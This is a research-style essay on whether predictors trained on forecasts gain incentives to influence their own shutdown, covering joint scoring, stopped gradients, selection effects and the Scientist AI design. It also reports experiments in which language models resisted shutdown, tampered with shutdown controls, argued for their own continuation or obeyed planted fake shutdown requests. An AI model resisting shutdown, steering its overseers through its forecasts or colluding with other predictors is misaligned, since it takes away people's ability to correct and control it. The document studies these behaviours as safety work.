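Scored weeks are also scarce. Erasing 5% of weekly forecasts gives two or three scored weeks a year and, at a leak probability of 0.2, about one recorded leak every two years. Erasing more forecasts would teach the predictor faster, but each erasure leaves the engineer without a forecast. Without one, in a week when the true risk is 0.35, he would leave the system running instead of calling the inspectors, who would have cut the risk to 0.01.

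In the discussion of *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant worries that learning would be extremely slow and that a long run of zero rewards could mislead the learner. Another suggests skipping the update after a read forecast and training the system in advance. Skipping the update doesn't change the best report, because a fixed *ε* multiplies every report's expected loss by the same factor. Training in advance would help the plant more, if it has old records to train on.

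*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes erasure as choosing an episode for training after the predictor has answered. The predictor can't behave noticeably differently in training and in use unless it can foresee that choice, perhaps because the team always erases on public holidays. In that case, its reports in the other weeks never affect its loss, so the score gives it no incentive to report honestly in those weeks.

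The predictor must not influence which forecasts are erased either. Suppose the plant manager insists that somebody read every forecast above 0.5. The team never erases those forecasts, so their loss is always zero, and the predictor does best by raising an alarm every week. The team can prevent this by choosing which forecasts to erase at random, without looking at them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer is erased, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second's answer. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* raises the same problem for separate organisations that each run their own oracle. To avoid it, they would all have to erase their answers in the same week. If two organisations each have an independent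 5% chance of erasure every week, that happens in only one week in 400 on average.

In the design from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so the plant wouldn't have to withhold any forecasts. But the answers would depend on the system's model of unread weeks, and there would never be a real unread week to check that model against.

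### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson designed joint scoring rules to get around Othman and Sandholm's result that a single predictor can gain by steering a decision maker towards the more predictable action. At least two predictors forecast what would happen under each action. Once the decision maker has acted and the outcome is known, each predictor's joint loss is

its own loss − the average loss of the others,

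where both terms use the same strictly proper scoring rule. The joint losses add up to zero, so one predictor can gain only at another's expense. If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, everyone's loss falls equally and the differences don't change.

The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities under every action. It also assumes that the decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, then picks the action that looks best. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and all predictors are honest about that action.

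The proof starts from the fact that every predictor has an expected joint loss of zero in equilibrium. Suppose the predictors make some action look better than the best one really is, so the decision maker takes an overrated action. Then at least one predictor can be honest about that action without changing the decision, because the decision maker still goes by the exaggerated forecast. The honest predictor beats the exaggerator, so its expected joint loss is below zero and the original reports weren't an equilibrium. Now suppose a predictor underrates the best action. Another predictor can get that action chosen by reporting it honestly, and then beats the one that underrated it.

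Hudson gives the example of an intensive-care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the actual chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A single predictor that minimises its loss will report exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care. If the hospital asks for separate forecasts with and without extra care, the predictor can claim that the care would make things worse.

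Suppose the first predictor puts the chance of death with extra care at 95%, while a rival honestly puts it at 20%. The hospital acts on the lower figure and provides the care. The expected Brier losses are 0.72 for the first predictor and 0.16 for the rival, so the lie gives the first predictor a joint loss of 0.56, the difference between the two.

The theorem allows false forecasts about actions not taken, but limits how false they can be. Suppose the true leak risk with the system running is 0.35, both predictors report 0.9, and the engineer shuts the system down. Either predictor could have kept the system running by reporting just under 0.3, and would have scored much better than the other. Under the Brier loss, the two can report the same false figure only if it is between 0.30 and 0.40, where switching to just under 0.3 would give neither an advantage. A single predictor could have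 reported 0.9 without penalty.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only this zero-sum form can achieve the result, and concludes that honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. Decision makers can get honest forecasts for several actions by choosing among them at random, and they can limit the choice to actions they find acceptable. The engineer therefore never has to run the system in a week when that would be reckless, whereas reweighting might require him to.

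Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in a simulated decision problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. The decision maker was more likely to choose actions with more favorable forecasts, and Hudson deliberately let the networks learn from how their forecasts changed the decision. Without joint scoring, the networks became the most accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, accuracy and results both continued to rise.

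One version of joint scoring used a frozen copy of the same network as the rival. Because the copy makes identical forecasts, the gap between the two losses is zero for every action, and the network gains nothing by shifting the decision. Training still improves each forecast, since the copy doesn't change during the update. In a second experiment, Hudson retrained networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision. The frozen copy worked about as well as blocking the networks from learning through the decision. Two slightly different forecasts from one network reduced the manipulation faster and further than blocking did. These results come from a toy problem, and Hudson lists more complex environments and real data as future work.

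### Shutdown between equal and unequal rivals

Joint scoring concerns the choice between actions, but the same subtraction can be used for a series of forecasts that a shutdown may cut short. Suppose two predictors forecast the pump every day, and the engineer switches both off together. If the true probability is *q*, the first predictor's expected joint Brier loss for a day is

(*p*₁ − *q*)² − (*p*₂ − *q*)².

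The unavoidable part, *q*(1 − *q*), has cancelled. This is a centred loss whose baseline comes from the rival, so the data team doesn't have to estimate it. If both predictors are honest and equally informed, each has an expected loss of zero on every remaining day, easy or hard, so a shutdown doesn't change either one's expected total. In the load-test week, stopping early on Thursday lowered a single predictor's loss by 1.00, but it gives these two no such reduction, and the data team can leave the missing days out.

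Under ordinary centring, an inaccurate predictor gained from being shut down. It no longer does if its rival's errors are equally large, because the two predictors' errors also cancel.

An unequal pair has a stake. Suppose only the first predictor has the vibration sensor, so its expected loss on a load-test day is 0.09 and its rival's is 0.25. Each day they continue, the first gains 0.16 in expectation and the second loses 0.16. With four days left, a shutdown therefore leaves the first 0.64 worse off in expectation and the second 0.64 better off.

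The effect on their forecasts depends on how the engineer combines them. In the two-forecast example, suppose both predictors know that the first day's risk is 0.4, but only one has the sensor on the second day. The engineer sets the chance of shutdown to one of the following figures.

| Chance of shutdown equals | Report with sensor | Report without sensor | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two reports | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
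| Lower report | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Higher report | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

When he averages the reports, the two distortions cancel and the chance of shutdown is the same as it would be with honest predictors, although both reports are wrong. If he uses the lower report, the better-informed predictor makes a shutdown less likely, and if he uses the higher one, its rival makes one more likely.

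Hudson acknowledges that the theorem needs predictors with the same information, and suggests that this matters less when both are part of one model. The experiments with two slightly different forecasts from one network support this, but the differences were random, so neither forecast had a lasting advantage. The experiments don't show what would happen if one predictor had a sensor and the other didn't. The data team can best protect itself by giving both predictors the same inputs and checking that their average losses stay close.

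### Collusion and direct action

Two predictors can't both gain by colluding, because their joint losses always add up to zero. With three or more, a group could try to gain at the expense of the rest, but an honest predictor that knows the true probabilities never has an expected joint loss above zero, whatever the others report. Working together can help when the decision maker averages three or more forecasts, because one honest predictor may be unable to correct the others. Hudson proves that if groups of predictors can change their reports together, the decision maker still makes the right decision, under a mild condition on the decision maker's preferences.

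These arguments assume that the predictors have no goals beyond their joint losses. Two predictors that acquired some other goal might cooperate to pursue it and accept a draw on accuracy. Hudson replies that such cooperation requires long-term planning, which training is less likely to produce when predictors gain nothing from changing the situations they will face. That makes collusion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

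Direct action on the world is a more serious problem, because competition can give a predictor a new stake in shutdown. Suppose the engineer asks both predictors whether the system will still be running tomorrow, and one of them can trip the circuit breaker. That predictor reports a 95% chance of shutdown while its rival reports 5%, and then it cuts the power. Its Brier loss is 0.0025 and its rival's is 0.9025, so it gains 0.90 by causing the shutdown. Hudson answers that a predictive model can, by default, do nothing except make predictions. Joint scoring can't enforce that restriction, so the plant has to keep the predictors away from the breaker.

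## Which training procedures would teach a predictor to influence its shutdown?

Even if a predictor could lower its loss by influencing its shutdown, training may never teach it to do so. An update can teach it to sway the engineer only if the update depends on how its forecasts affected him. Two earlier examples serve as test cases. In the two-forecast example, the honest first report is 0.4, but under a plain sum of losses, a report of 0.525 has the lowest expected total because it makes a shutdown more likely. In the coolant-leak example with the gradual stopping rule, the report that matches its own consequences is 0.168, and the report with the lowest expected loss is 0.214.

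The table shows where four training procedures tend to lead. Its entries, like the other plant calculations below, are original and not published results.

| Training procedure | What an update depends on | Two-forecast example | Leak example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on a fixed dataset | Outcomes that the forecast can't change | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Repeated retraining on data shaped by earlier forecasts | Outcomes after the engineer has reacted | 0.400 | 0.168 |
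| Reinforcement learning on live episodes | The total loss that followed each report | 0.525 | 0.214 |
| Selection among models by deployed accuracy | The total loss that each model collected | 0.525 | 0.214 |

The figure of 0.200 assumes that the dataset comes from weeks when the system kept running and nobody acted on a forecast.

### Learning from records

When a predictor trains on a fixed dataset, the pump has already failed or survived on every day in the log. Changing the forecast for one of those days from 0.4 to 0.5 affects the predictor's loss only through the forecast's accuracy. The log may include shutdowns that an older system's forecasts caused, but the new forecasts can't cause any more.

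Such a predictor may still learn a lot about shutdowns. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes thinking about the future from valuing it. To predict the next move in a chess game, a model may have to work out how the opponent will reply several moves later, even if it cares only about the accuracy of that prediction. Similarly, a predictor may learn the engineer's threshold because it helps explain the maintenance records, but training on those records doesn't reward it for using the threshold to influence a shutdown.

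After deployment, the data team may add the new outcomes to the dataset and train again. These outcomes reflect the engineer's reactions to the forecasts, which is why the forecast in the leak example moved from 0.2 to 0.168. Those reactions affect retraining only by changing the leak rate that the next forecast has to match. Retraining never compares the loss that followed a report of 0.20 with the loss that would have followed 0.25, so it can't teach the predictor that higher reports make the week easier to predict.

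### Where the gradient stops

Treutlein and Hudson explain this difference with stopped gradients, in an analysis that later became part of the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues. Most training programs work out how the loss would change if the forecast rose slightly, then move the forecast in the direction that lowers the loss. If *f*(*p*) is the probability of the event after a report of *p*, the slope of the expected Brier loss is

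2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) + *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*).

The first term comes from the report's inaccuracy, and the second from its influence on the event. A stopped gradient treats *f*(*p*) as a fixed number while computing the slope, which removes the second term. The remaining slope is zero exactly where the report equals the probability it produces.

Ordinary supervised training stops the gradient at the outcome by default. After the predictor issues a forecast *p* and the outcome *y* occurs, the program differentiates (*p* − *y*)², treating *y* as a constant. The derivative is 2(*p* − *y*), which averages 2(*p* − *f*(*p*)). The program has no formula for how the engineer responds to forecasts, so it can't compute how a different forecast would have changed his decision.

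The same thing happens when the data team adds up losses over a live episode. In the two-forecast example, the second loss doesn't contain the first report *p*, although the engineer's reaction to *p* determines whether there is a second loss. The slope for the first report is therefore 2(*p* − 0.4) on average, and training leads to 0.4. This holds for any fixed fill value, including 0 and 1. The best report under the plain sum is 0.525, but training doesn't lead there because the slope leaves out the effect of *p* on whether there is a second loss.

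The protection covers influence only, so other faults in the scoring still do damage:

- If the data team fills a gap with *p*(1 − *p*), the fill value contains the report and the program differentiates it too, so training leads to the overconfident report found earlier.
- If faults knock out the log, the remaining outcomes still understate the risk.
- If every forecast above 0.4 stops the log before anyone records the outcome, those forecasts never receive a loss. A predictor that starts at 0.6 when the true risk is 0.1 may keep raising false alarms, because no outcome ever corrects it.

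The last predictor causes its own shutdown again and again, but only because training has no evidence against the forecast it started with.

Treutlein and Hudson also show that repeated retraining reaches the fixed point from any starting forecast under the condition, given earlier, that guarantees there is only one. Small gradient steps settle near a fixed point under a weaker condition, as long as the event's probability there either rises more slowly than the report or falls, even steeply, as the report rises. Suppose that, over the relevant range, the event's probability is 0.9 − 1.5*p* because people overreact to warnings. Retraining from 0.40 gives 0.30, then 0.45, then 0.225, in ever wider swings, but small gradient steps lead to 0.36, where the report equals the event's probability.

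When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast and the details of the training procedure determine which one training reaches. If the engineer shuts the system down with probability equal to the reported forecast, every forecast is correct on average, so training doesn't push the forecast up or down on average. But if each update moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, chance eventually carries it towards 0 or 1. A predictor that starts at 0.3 has a 30% chance of becoming certain of its own shutdown, and its forecast then causes the shutdown. A data team that saw this might suspect that the predictor was aiming for shutdown, although training did not favour either outcome.

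Treutlein and Hudson prefer stopped gradients to training that optimises the effect of a forecast, but they would rather have predictors forecast only things the predictors can't influence. They warn that a system searching for a fixed point may still optimise outcomes to find one. Even with the correct incentive in training, the trained model may pursue a different objective on new questions.

### Learning from the result of each report

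In reinforcement learning, a policy-gradient method samples slightly different reports from the predictor and makes those followed by a lower total loss more common. It doesn't need a formula for the engineer's reaction, because the total already includes the effect of that reaction. In the two-forecast example, a small increase from the honest report of 0.4 lowers the expected total loss by a quarter of that increase. Training therefore raises the report until it reaches 0.525.

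Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about Q-functions, which store an estimated score for each possible report. When the forecast changes the event itself, if the program tries reports at random and records the score that follows each one, the report with the best estimate will be the one with the best expected score, including the effect of that influence. The earlier result that Q-learning stays at 0.4 in the two-forecast example concerned only an interruption's effect on later losses, and it relied on the learner's estimate of the loss it would have had had it kept running.

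Rewarding each forecast separately solves only part of the problem. It keeps the first report at 0.4 in the two-forecast example, but in the leak example the predictor makes only one forecast, and the loss on that forecast falls when it brings in the inspectors. The predictor therefore still learns to report 0.214.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares long-horizon and short-horizon systems in a related setting. In simulations, a long-horizon recommender trained by reinforcement learning scored 7.49 on user engagement, while a short-horizon one scored 5.71. The long-horizon system did worse on measures of undesirable shifts in users' preferences. In these first tests, the researchers had direct access to how the simulated users changed, which nobody has for real users or a real engineer.

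If a data team trains a forecaster by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers the forecaster can't affect, the honest report has the best expected score. Turtel and colleagues used market questions of this general kind. That changes when people act on the training forecasts before the outcomes arrive.

### Selecting the models that score well

A data team can also select for influence over shutdown when it chooses among finished models. Suppose it trains three versions by supervised learning, and ordinary errors make their first reports in the two-forecast example differ, at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. The team can compare the versions on live episodes, where the engineer reacts to the reports, or on a fixed record that includes both days.

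| First report | Expected total on live episodes | Expected total on a fixed record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.405 | 0.493 |
| 0.40 | 0.390 | 0.490 |
| 0.45 | 0.380 | 0.493 |

On the fixed record, errors in either direction carry the same penalty. On live episodes, the version that overstates the risk scores better than the accurate one because its predictions lead to more shutdowns. Its total penalty is lower about 69% of the time after 100 live episodes each, and about 94% of the time after 1,000. The team will probably keep this version, even though none of the versions learned anything about the engineer.

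*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes the two comparisons for language models that people use interactively. An offline benchmark tests every model on the same distribution of tasks, while a live experiment tests each model on the distribution it induces. Live experiments can also hide real progress, because users who have learned that an old model fails at a task may not try that task on the new one. At the plant, an engineer who always switched off the old predictor before load tests may do the same with a much better one, and the new predictor's live total would then show none of the improvement.

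In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of such selection in the prediction task used earlier to illustrate hidden incentives. In that task, the wrong prediction immediately adds at least 0.25 to the squared error, but removes all the random variation in a second quantity at the next step. The wrong prediction therefore reduces the long-run loss if that variation would have added more than 0.25.

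The outer loop, population-based training, regularly overwrites the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes the learning rates. Larger populations failed the test more often, probably because they were more likely to contain an exceptional learner for the loop to copy. Shorter intervals between copying rounds also led to more failures, since they gave the loop more chances to select.

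The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but costs 1 in the next. The agent is supposed to care only about the current round, so it should defect. A simple policy-gradient learner did, but adding population-based training often led to cooperation, even when agents were scored on only one round at a time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that cooperation is still selected in the one-round case because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperators tend to have better scores.

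A learner can pick up this correlation without any outer loop. Q-learning still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even when it gave later rewards no weight. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly observed cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection, and the two moves came to look about equally good. A predictor at the plant could make a similar mistake if alarming forecasts lead to a shutdown and an overhaul that makes the following week easy to predict. If it often repeats its alarms and can't observe the overhaul, it might learn to associate alarms with low losses.

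Evidence from language models is limited. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports an experiment in which a model played against a copy of itself. After reinforcement learning, the model was more favourable to causal decision theory, in which an action's value depends only on what it causes, not on what it reveals about a copy's choice. That fits the idea that ordinary updates don't teach a model to exploit the correlation between its choice and its copy's, but the experiment involved neither selection among models nor shutdown.

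### Attempts to hide the incentive again

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes the next step easier therefore improves the score of whichever rival arrives next. Context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

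At the plant, context swapping would mean sending each predictor to a different site every day. One predictor's false alarm on Monday might then cause a shutdown that prevents another predictor's Tuesday forecasts. To stop a predictor from returning to a site before the data team compares weekly totals, the team would need more than seven similar sites whose shutdowns didn't affect one another.

Context swapping did not work in a third, more complex experiment with a simulated news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked their recommendations used the service more. With 20 learners and selection every ten steps, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience usually narrowed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The extra change in interests appeared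 only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on weak models could have missed it.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) found a similar effect in a recommender of this kind under population-based training. The system gradually attracted predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable. The paper's remedy is to have the outer loop score each recommender by how well it would have done if users' tastes had stayed fixed, while still giving credit for loyalty earned through good service. This added less than 15% to the training time.

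The equivalent at the plant would be to score each model as if its forecasts had left the engineer's decision unchanged. For every week he interrupted, the data team would need to estimate the losses that would have followed if he hadn't, which a neutral fill value also requires. The simulation's designers had this information because they wrote its rules. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* also found that removing the incentive wasn't enough for safety, since even random recommendations caused some drift in users' tastes, and honest forecasts will likewise cause some shutdowns.

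### The Scientist AI predictor

Bengio and colleagues try to exclude this kind of feedback from the start in a design they call Scientist AI. Its predictor assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Training begins with a fixed dataset, *D*, and a prior, *P*₀, which gives every candidate causal model of the world some initial probability. The target is the Bayesian posterior,

*P*₀(statement | *D*),

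which is the probability of the statement once the prior takes the whole dataset into account. The training loss is zero only if every answer matches this target. The posterior may be wrong if the data are poor, but nothing that happens after deployment can change it during that training run.

The dataset also separates facts from claims. It records a measurement as a fact, but it records a report that the pump is safe as a statement by a particular person on a particular date. The predictor must then work out whether the claim is true, and has no incentive to repeat it just because people often do.

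The design represents each forecast that people will read as a variable that somebody sets from outside, so the predictor can answer questions such as "How likely is a leak if we release a forecast of 0.2?" An outside observer who learned that an expert had forecast 0.9 might take that as evidence of a damaged pump, but the predictor must not treat its own released forecast as evidence in this way. Setting the forecast changes the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past, and no training signal passes back through the released forecast.

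Separate software, called the scaffold, then decides what to release. It looks for a figure that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effects of releasing it. If there are several, the scaffold chooses by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. The predictor may therefore model its effect on the engineer in detail, but training doesn't reward it for having that effect.

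The ban on consequence-dependent signals covers predicted and desired effects of deployment as well as actual ones. The data team can still choose between saved versions of the predictor by comparing their errors on the fixed dataset. Lu and Bengio (2026) write in *AI Safety* that the predictor can forecast how an action might change the world, but causing the change doesn't improve its training objective.

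One way to build such an objective is to use a stopped gradient again. The predictor first learns beliefs that explain the dataset, then learns to make forecasts from those beliefs. Stopping the gradient prevents forecast errors from changing the beliefs. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this method satisfies the formal version of their requirement.

### Relabelling the future

Formally, the question is whether training would treat two futures alike if their labels were swapped. A permitted relabelling maps each possible world in the predictor's model to one with the same past, and preserves the prior probability of every event. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the relabelled version of every question the same probability as the original. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this property. They don't expect a partly trained predictor to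 have it, so they instead require that relabelling the futures not change the probability of any training update.

Suppose a training process favoured one of two equally accurate predictors because deploying it made a preferred event more likely. If a relabelling swapped that event with an equally likely one, the process would have to favour the other predictor, so it would fail the test. Bengio and colleagues make this argument informally and leave the exact relationship between the ban and the symmetry to future work.

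They illustrate the symmetry with a random walk. A marker on a number line moves one step right or left at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the released forecast, kept between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is accurate once released, so accuracy alone wouldn't stop a predictor from steering the marker. To bring the marker to 5, it could forecast 3/4 whenever the marker was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

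Exchanging left and right is a permitted relabelling here, which rules out this strategy. If the predictor gives a rightward step a probability of 3/4 at position 3, it must give a rightward step a probability of 1/4 at position −3. Any bias towards 5 at one position therefore requires an equal bias towards −5 at the opposite position.

Bengio and colleagues note that the predictor could still steer the marker towards the centre, because the mirror image of 0 is 0. They add that the protection depends on how many relabellings move an event to a distinct alternative that the predictor's limited language can describe, which they haven't analysed. The example also assumes that the prior treats all released forecasts as equally likely, since otherwise exchanging left and right would change the prior.

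### A shutdown that leaves no gap in the loss

The following application to shutdown is original. If the data team trains the plant's predictor in this way, the loss contains only terms from the fixed dataset. The training loss is the same whether or not the engineer switches the system off on Wednesday, because the deployed week adds no terms to it. The design therefore meets the condition for shutdown neutrality, and the team doesn't need a fill value or an estimate of the remaining loss.

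Older interruptions may still appear in the dataset as missing outcomes. The design includes variables that represent which observations entered the dataset, so the posterior can treat a gap as evidence. Suppose faults occur on 20% of days, half of them stop the day's outcome from being logged, and nothing else does. A predictor trained only on the logged days would estimate a fault rate of 0.11, but one that accounted for the cause of the gaps could count every missing day as a fault and recover the true rate of 0.2.

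The formal symmetry adds less protection here than in the random walk. A permitted relabelling can exchange a shutdown with continued running only if the two are equally likely given the past, so none can when the chance of shutdown is between 5% and 30%. A relabelling could exchange the stopped weeks with an equally likely part of the running weeks, but the predictor's language may have no way to describe that part. If the licence expires on Wednesday, the past already determines the shutdown, so no relabelling can move it.

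A predictor can satisfy the symmetry and still keep itself running. A predictor that answers 0.02 to every question is consequence-invariant, because relabelling a question never changes its answer, and it keeps running because its answer never reaches the engineer's threshold of 0.4. Training on accuracy, rather than the symmetry, rules this predictor out. Most of the protection against a predictor influencing its shutdown therefore comes from keeping deployed episodes out of the loss and out of the choice between versions.

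The argument that dangerous predictors are rare has less force for a single decision, because one error could be enough to change it. Bengio and colleagues imagine a harm that requires 10,000 separate errors. If each error had a 1% chance and they were independent, which their theorem doesn't assume, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. By the same arithmetic, a single error, such as a forecast of 0.39 instead of 0.41, would have a 1% chance.

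The scaffold can also distort a shutdown decision when the predictor is perfectly honest. In the earlier case where no forecast comes true, the threshold is 0.3, and the risk is 0.35 if the system runs and 0.01 if the inspectors take over. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold can then release the forecast closest to the risk that would result from releasing it. A forecast just below 0.3 is wrong by about 0.05, while a forecast of 0.3 is wrong by 0.29. The scaffold would release the lower forecast, and the engineer would keep running a system whose risk is above his threshold. The data team could see this problem in the scaffold's rule and change the rule, for example by asking for separate forecasts with and without a shutdown.

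### Discarding interrupted deployments

Bengio and colleagues allow outcomes from a deployment to be used for training, but only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later training run. They require that nobody choose the data to produce a particular effect, and consider it very unlikely that the data would be selected that way by accident. Yet a data team might routinely discard interrupted weeks because they are incomplete, and the forecasts may have influenced which weeks were interrupted.

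Discarding interrupted episodes can bias the next predictor. Suppose half of all weeks have a leak risk of 0.02 and half a risk of 0.50, and the engineer stops the system in half of the risky ones. The average risk is 0.26 over all weeks but 0.18 over the weeks that remain. A predictor that can tell the two kinds of week apart still learns the right risk for each, but one that can't will report 0.18 every week. If the engineer checks the pump closely only when a forecast exceeds 0.2, he will no longer check it closely, and the interruptions may stop.

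This bias in the data doesn't yet select predictors for avoiding shutdown. Selection returns if the next generation inherits something from the surviving deployments. Suppose half of the deployed versions honestly report 0.4 and the other half report 0.025, and the engineer stops each with probability equal to its report. The honest versions finish 60% of their episodes and the others 97.5%. If the data team keeps only the finished episodes and trains new versions to reproduce the forecasts in them, 62% of the new versions will report 0.025. After five rounds, the share is 92%. No loss rewarded these versions for staying on, but the engineer's decisions determined which forecasts the next generation copied.

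Training the predictor on outcomes instead of old forecasts avoids that inheritance. The Scientist AI dataset would include a forecast of 0.025 as a record that an earlier system had issued it. The pump's failures would count as evidence against the forecast, so the next predictor would have no reason to copy it. But the team could still reintroduce selection for avoiding shutdown if it started the next run from the weights of versions that had avoided shutdown, or kept the training settings that had produced them. Bengio and colleagues rule out both practices by excluding any process in which deployment outcomes influence the selection of future predictors.

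The data team can reduce the bias by keeping interrupted weeks in the dataset and noting when and why each one stopped. If it has to discard some, it should at least record the rule it used, so the next predictor can adjust for the missing weeks.

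## Is a shutdown-neutral loss enough to make a predictor accept shutdown?

A shutdown-neutral loss gives a predictor no reason to prevent its own shutdown or to help with it. It also can't cancel a motive from elsewhere, such as the text the predictor learned from or a larger program that uses its forecasts. The plant examples below are original calculations.

### Indifference and cooperation

Soares and colleagues want more from a system than indifference to shutdown. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or switch it off and doesn't deceive its programmers. It should also repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and make sure any new systems it builds can be shut down too.

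The compensated agent described earlier fails the last of these requirements. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machinery halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this takes work. Suppose the work lowers the agent's normal utility by 1 unit, and skipping it makes a shutdown 100 units worse. The compensation after a press cancels out the 100 units, so the agent skips the work to avoid losing 1 unit. Soares and colleagues prove that it makes this choice however small that loss and however bad the shutdown.

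The same reasoning applies to a broken button, because repairing or reporting it takes effort and gains the agent nothing. But an agent told to preserve the button above all else might use valuable resources checking again and again that it could still shut down.

A shutdown-neutral predictor also has no incentive to keep its off switch working. It doesn't build machinery or repair switches, so the main problem is that it has no incentive to warn the engineer if the switch is broken. If the engineer asks how likely the switch is to work, a proper scoring rule can give the predictor an incentive to answer honestly. Suppose the maintenance records imply a probability of 0.5. If the engineer tests the switch on randomly chosen days and the data team scores the forecasts for those days, reporting 0.5 gives the lowest expected loss, however rare the tests are.

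The wording of the question can give the predictor a reason to understate a fault. Suppose the engineer asks whether the switch will work on Friday, and repairs it if the reported chance is below 0.9. After a repair, the switch works with probability 0.99. The expected Brier loss is then about 0.02 for a report just under 0.9 and 0.25 for a report of 0.5. Both reports lead to a repair, but the first makes a serious fault look minor. The engineer can avoid this by asking whether the switch works now and testing it before any repair.

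A lack of cooperation is therefore less serious in a predictor than in an agent, as long as somebody asks the right questions. The predictor won't warn the engineer about a hazard that none of his questions cover.

### Motives that the loss never contained

Training can also produce a tendency to avoid shutdown that the loss never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to predict human text may learn to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. For example, if a machine in a story learns that its owners will switch it off, an accurate model has to predict pleading or sabotage as often as human authors would write them. This becomes a problem if the model acts as that character when somebody wants to switch the model off.

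*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on short exchanges that treat continued operation as worth preserving. In one, the answer to "Are you alive?" explains that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. This fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the example text, not for staying on. The researchers then tested the models in 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. In a conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model clearly argued for staying on but didn't refuse or deceive anyone.

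A neutral loss opposes such a tendency only weakly. In the two-forecast example with a fill value of 0.25, suppose the predictor acts as if a shutdown added an extra 0.1 to its loss. Its first report falls from 0.4 to 0.35, which adds 0.0025 to the expected recorded loss. The data team would need to score about 1,500 first forecasts for the gap between its average loss and an honest predictor's to reach two standard errors.

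### Experiments on shutdown resistance

The experiments on shutdown resistance tested agents given tasks rather than predictors scored on forecasts. In the best-known one, Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen language models to solve a series of maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, they told the models that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

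Instructions strongly affected how often models resisted shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered the rate only to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered the rate to 2%. Thorstad reports that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Resistance stayed at zero even when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them.

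In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to reduce this dependence on wording. They gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model had to finish its analyses before its virtual machine shut down, and could tamper with the shutdown controls to gain time. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, though not all of these shortcuts involved shutdown. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

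In a much larger test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on programming tasks and asked seven recent models to respond. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of responses on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real software developers.

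Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they planted fake shutdown requests in files the agents read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench, the set of tasks with the most non-compliance.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without check | Stopped by a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
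| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

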